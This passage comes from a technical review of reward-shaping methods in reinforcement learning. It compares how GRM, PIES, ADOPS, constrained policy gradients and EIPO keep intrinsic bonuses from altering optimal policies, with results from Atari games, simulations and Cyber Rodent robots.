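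| Reward | Training steps before the agent was reliable | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | Never reliable | – |
| Primary plus bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Bonus repaid at the end of the episode | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Bonus repaid after 10 steps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Bonus repaid after 1 step | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The last three rows show versions that first subtract the average bonus from each bonus, so that the later deductions also average zero. Without this step, the agent whose bonuses were all deducted at the end never learned the task, probably because the large final penalty discouraged it from finishing.

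If the delay before repayment is short, the agent soon discovers that bonuses are worthless, and they stop guiding it. With γ = 0.99 and repayment one step later, a steady bonus of 1 becomes a penalty of about 0.01 per step. In an easier setting, where the control also learned the task, the version with a one-step delay took longer than the control. If the delay is long, the agent learns the wrong values first and has to unlearn them.

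In another test, an agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff, a task it could learn easily without a bonus. It found the optimal route in about 500 episodes with the primary reward alone. *Random network distillation* (RND) adds a bonus for reaching states where one neural network can't yet predict the output of another, fixed network. With this bonus, the agent needed around 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards. With the converted bonuses that had the average subtracted, it took about as long as the control, so the conversion removed most of the distraction.

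In long episodes, the penalty needed to cancel an earlier bonus can become very large, because it has to offset discounting. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards. Agents that received the whole penalty at the end of the episode never scored a point. Agents that received each penalty one step after the bonus did score, but significantly less than agents trained with the unconverted RND bonus.

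Another experiment adapted PIES to fade the RND bonus over the first half of training. These agents did well at first, but their scores dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The method preserves the optimal policy by removing the bonus, but the agents still needed its guidance.

### Allowing bonuses to depend on actions

GRM requires the future return from the bonus to be the same whatever the agent does next, which is stricter than policy invariance requires. Suppose one route has a primary return of 10 and another has 6. The added reward could favour the first route by any amount, or the second by anything less than 4, and the first would still be best. *Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), which Forbes, Wang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses this freedom.

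The program keeps separate value estimates for the primary reward (V_P and Q_P) and the added reward (V_A). For each action, it calculates

T = [Q_P(s, a) − V_P(s)] + [F + γV_A(s′) − V_A(s)]

The first bracket is the action's advantage under the primary reward, and the second is an estimate of its advantage under the added reward. The program then changes the added reward F only if it would reverse the verdict of the first bracket:

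- If the first bracket is negative but T is greater than −ε, the program lowers F until T equals −ε, where ε is a very small positive number.
- If the first bracket is zero or positive but T is negative, it raises F until T is zero.

In the three-state example, going back from B has a primary advantage of 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. A bonus of 0.1 for moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the value of going back, so T is −0.10 and the program does nothing. A bonus of 0.5 adds 0.45, which makes T 0.26. The program then subtracts slightly more than 0.26 from the robot's reward for going back, so going straight to the goal is best again. The robot keeps the whole bonus for its first move to B, so its return from the added reward depends on its actions.

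These calculations use the values of the optimal policy, which a real learner doesn't know. The practical version instead estimates the values of the current policy. Its proof first treats these values as exact and assumes that the learning algorithm converges only to "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives a policy that does better under any mixture of the two policies. When the values are approximate, the guarantee also requires the estimates to converge. Unlike GRM, ADOPS doesn't need episodes to end, and the bonus may depend on later actions.

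In Montezuma's Revenge, all three versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES and GRM, but only the best version scored significantly higher than the plain RND bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs for each). That version introduces the corrections gradually because the value estimates are unreliable early in training, so it doesn't apply its full protection until the end of training. The evidence for ADOPS comes from this one video game.

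### Task rewards as constraints

Constraint methods don't need to convert the added reward. In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning* (Uchibe and Doya, 2008), each robot learned to maximise its intrinsic reward, while the task rewards acted as constraints. The experiment used three Cyber Rodents in a 6 by 5 metre walled area with battery packs and four obstacles. The robots received task rewards for avoiding collisions, capturing batteries and "mating", which meant exchanging their programs' parameters by infrared. Evolution searched for intrinsic rewards for seeing batteries and other robots.

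After about 130 minutes, all three robots had learned to forage well enough to keep themselves supplied with batteries. The evolved rewards encouraged them to approach batteries and each other. Without the constraints, a robot just wandered around. This comparison removes the task rewards and keeps the intrinsic ones, so it shows that the constraints mattered but not how much the intrinsic rewards sped up learning.

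Uchibe and Doya, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, explain the learning method. As before, θ defines the policy. Let g₁(θ) be the average intrinsic reward per step, and g₂(θ), g₃(θ) and so on the average task rewards. The problem is to

maximise g₁(θ), subject to gᵢ(θ) ≥ Gᵢ for every task reward i

where the designer chooses each threshold Gᵢ. After each episode, the program estimates all the averages and their gradients. If every task reward is above its threshold, it follows the gradient of the intrinsic reward. Otherwise the update is

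θ ← θ + α₁P∇g₁ + α₂d

The matrix P removes any part of the intrinsic gradient that would change the task rewards now at or below their thresholds. The vector d moves the policy back towards meeting those thresholds. The step sizes are α₁ and α₂. For example, if the intrinsic gradient is (2, −1) and the gradient of a violated task reward is (0, 1), the projection leaves (2, 0). The robot can then increase its intrinsic reward without further reducing the task reward, while d increases the task reward.

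Uchibe and Doya compared this constrained method with adding all the rewards, on a simulated problem with three states, one intrinsic reward and three task rewards. In one state, an action had an intrinsic reward of 2 and task rewards of 1, −1 and 0. These sum to 2, so a learner trained on the sum chose this action and violated the constraint on the second task reward. Over 20 runs, the constrained method met all the thresholds early and found the optimal policy. Another method followed the gradient of a task reward when its constraint was violated, and the intrinsic gradient otherwise. It met the thresholds later and failed to maximise the intrinsic reward.

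The thresholds also determine what the robot does. In a second simulation, an arm had an intrinsic reward for being near any of four objects. Touching the square earned a positive task reward, touching the star earned a negative one, and touching the circle or triangle earned nothing. With a threshold of zero, the arm learned to avoid the star but had no added incentive to touch the square. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.5, the arm gradually stopped touching anything but the square. A constraint of this kind guarantees at most that the task reward reaches the required minimum, and a designer may not know how high a minimum the robot can achieve.

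### Using another policy as the standard

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, set the standard as high as possible. Their constraint requires a policy trained with intrinsic reward to earn as much primary reward as the best policy for the primary reward alone. Nobody knows that best return during training, so their method, EIPO, trains a second policy on the primary reward to estimate it. The main policy trains on

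(1 + α) r_primary + r_intrinsic

and the program updates α, which can't be negative, by

α ← α − β [J_primary(main) − J_primary(second)]

J_primary is again the expected primary return, and β sets the size of the update. If the main policy has a lower primary return than the second one, α rises and the primary reward counts for more. For example, if β = 0.01 and the main policy's return is 80 while the second policy's is 100, α rises by 0.2. If α was 1 before, the weight of the intrinsic reward relative to the primary reward falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

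The second policy resembles a primary-only control run during training, but it isn't independent of the first. Only one policy collects experience at a time, and the program estimates the other's return from the same data, which works only while the two behave similarly. The two policies also share part of their network when they learn from images. If neither has found primary reward, their returns are equal and α stays the same, so the constraint doesn't interfere with exploration.

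Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with RND bonuses on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated that RND with a fixed weight had a 0.49 probability of outperforming training on the primary reward alone, so the bonus helped and hurt about equally often. For EIPO, the probability was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.67. EIPO's probability of outperforming a version whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule was 0.59. α rose over time in most games but fell in some, so a schedule that only reduces the bonus would have been wrong for those games.

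EIPO did about as well as the best version of RND on the games where RND already helped. On simulated robots, it also matched or beat whichever did better, RND or the primary reward alone. The gains were less consistent with a different intrinsic reward, possibly because the researchers hadn't retuned the starting value of α or the step size.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the second policy by comparing the robot with its own past. The standard is R̂, the highest average primary return so far, and the update is

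λ ← λ − η [J_primary − R̂]

where η is a step size. The intrinsic reward has a weight of 1/λ, up to a fixed limit. Whenever the robot does worse than its record, λ rises and the intrinsic reward counts for less. On four simulated tasks with sparse rewards, three of them with robots, this method had normalised scores between 0.97 and 1. With a constant weight, the scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.74. The record is easy to keep but isn't a measure of what is possible. A robot that has found only a poor solution has a low record, and one lucky estimate can set the standard too high.

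Other recent work on robots constrains their behaviour. The 2026 project on lunar-surface robots, for instance, scaled down the reward whenever the robot broke a limit. This discourages the robot from breaking limits to earn more task reward, whereas EIPO protects the task reward from an added signal.

### What each method requires and guarantees

| Method | What it requires | Guarantee | Learning speed in tests | Real robots |
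|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential learned from advice, with correction | Advice in the form of a reward | Same optimal policies | Slower than the control, even with good advice | No |
| PIES | Advice and a date for it to end | Ordinary learning after that date | Faster with good advice, but scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge | No |
| GRM | Episodes that end, and bonuses that don't depend on later actions | Same optimal policies | Often faster on small grids, but worse than the plain bonus in Montezuma's Revenge | No |
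| ADOPS | Accurate value estimates and a stable final policy | Same optimal policies | One version beat the plain bonus in one game | No |
| Constrained policy gradient | A threshold for each task reward | Aims for the thresholds, not the optimum | Foraging after about 130 minutes | Three Cyber Rodents |
| EIPO | A second policy that behaves similarly | No exact guarantee in practice | Usually better than the control on Atari | No |
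| Comparison with the best past return | The robot's own record | No exact guarantee | Better than a constant weight in simulation | No |

Conversion methods have stronger theoretical guarantees, but the conversion often weakens the signal. Constraint methods preserve more of the signal and have done better across a wide range of tasks, but they rely on noisy estimates of how well the robot is doing. None of the tests compares the two families directly on a robot. The only hardware experiment is also the oldest, and its task was much simpler than the manipulation tasks for which engineers now train progress models.

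The guarantees for conversion also depend on details of the training program. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a potential may depend on the learner's own estimates, as in Harutyunyan and colleagues' method. A proof may then cover only the combined system of learner and environment, without showing that the original task keeps the same optimal policies. As with any changing potential, stored experience is also a risk unless the program recalculates both potentials in each stored reward.

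### The limits of the primary reward

All these methods use the written primary reward as the standard. Suppose the task is to open the middle drawer, as in Luo and colleagues' work, and an added signal also rewards the robot for pulling the upper one. GRM would cancel that reward but would not penalise the pull, because the primary reward doesn't. EIPO would reduce the signal's weight only if the robot opened the middle drawer less often.

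Conversion also cancels penalties for unwanted behaviour, just as rewriting them as potentials would. A designer who wants gentler motion has to either include a torque penalty in the primary reward or set a separate constraint on torque, as Uchibe and Doya did for collisions. Separate constraints prevent a good task score from hiding unwanted behaviour, but they cover only the behaviour that the designer thought to measure.
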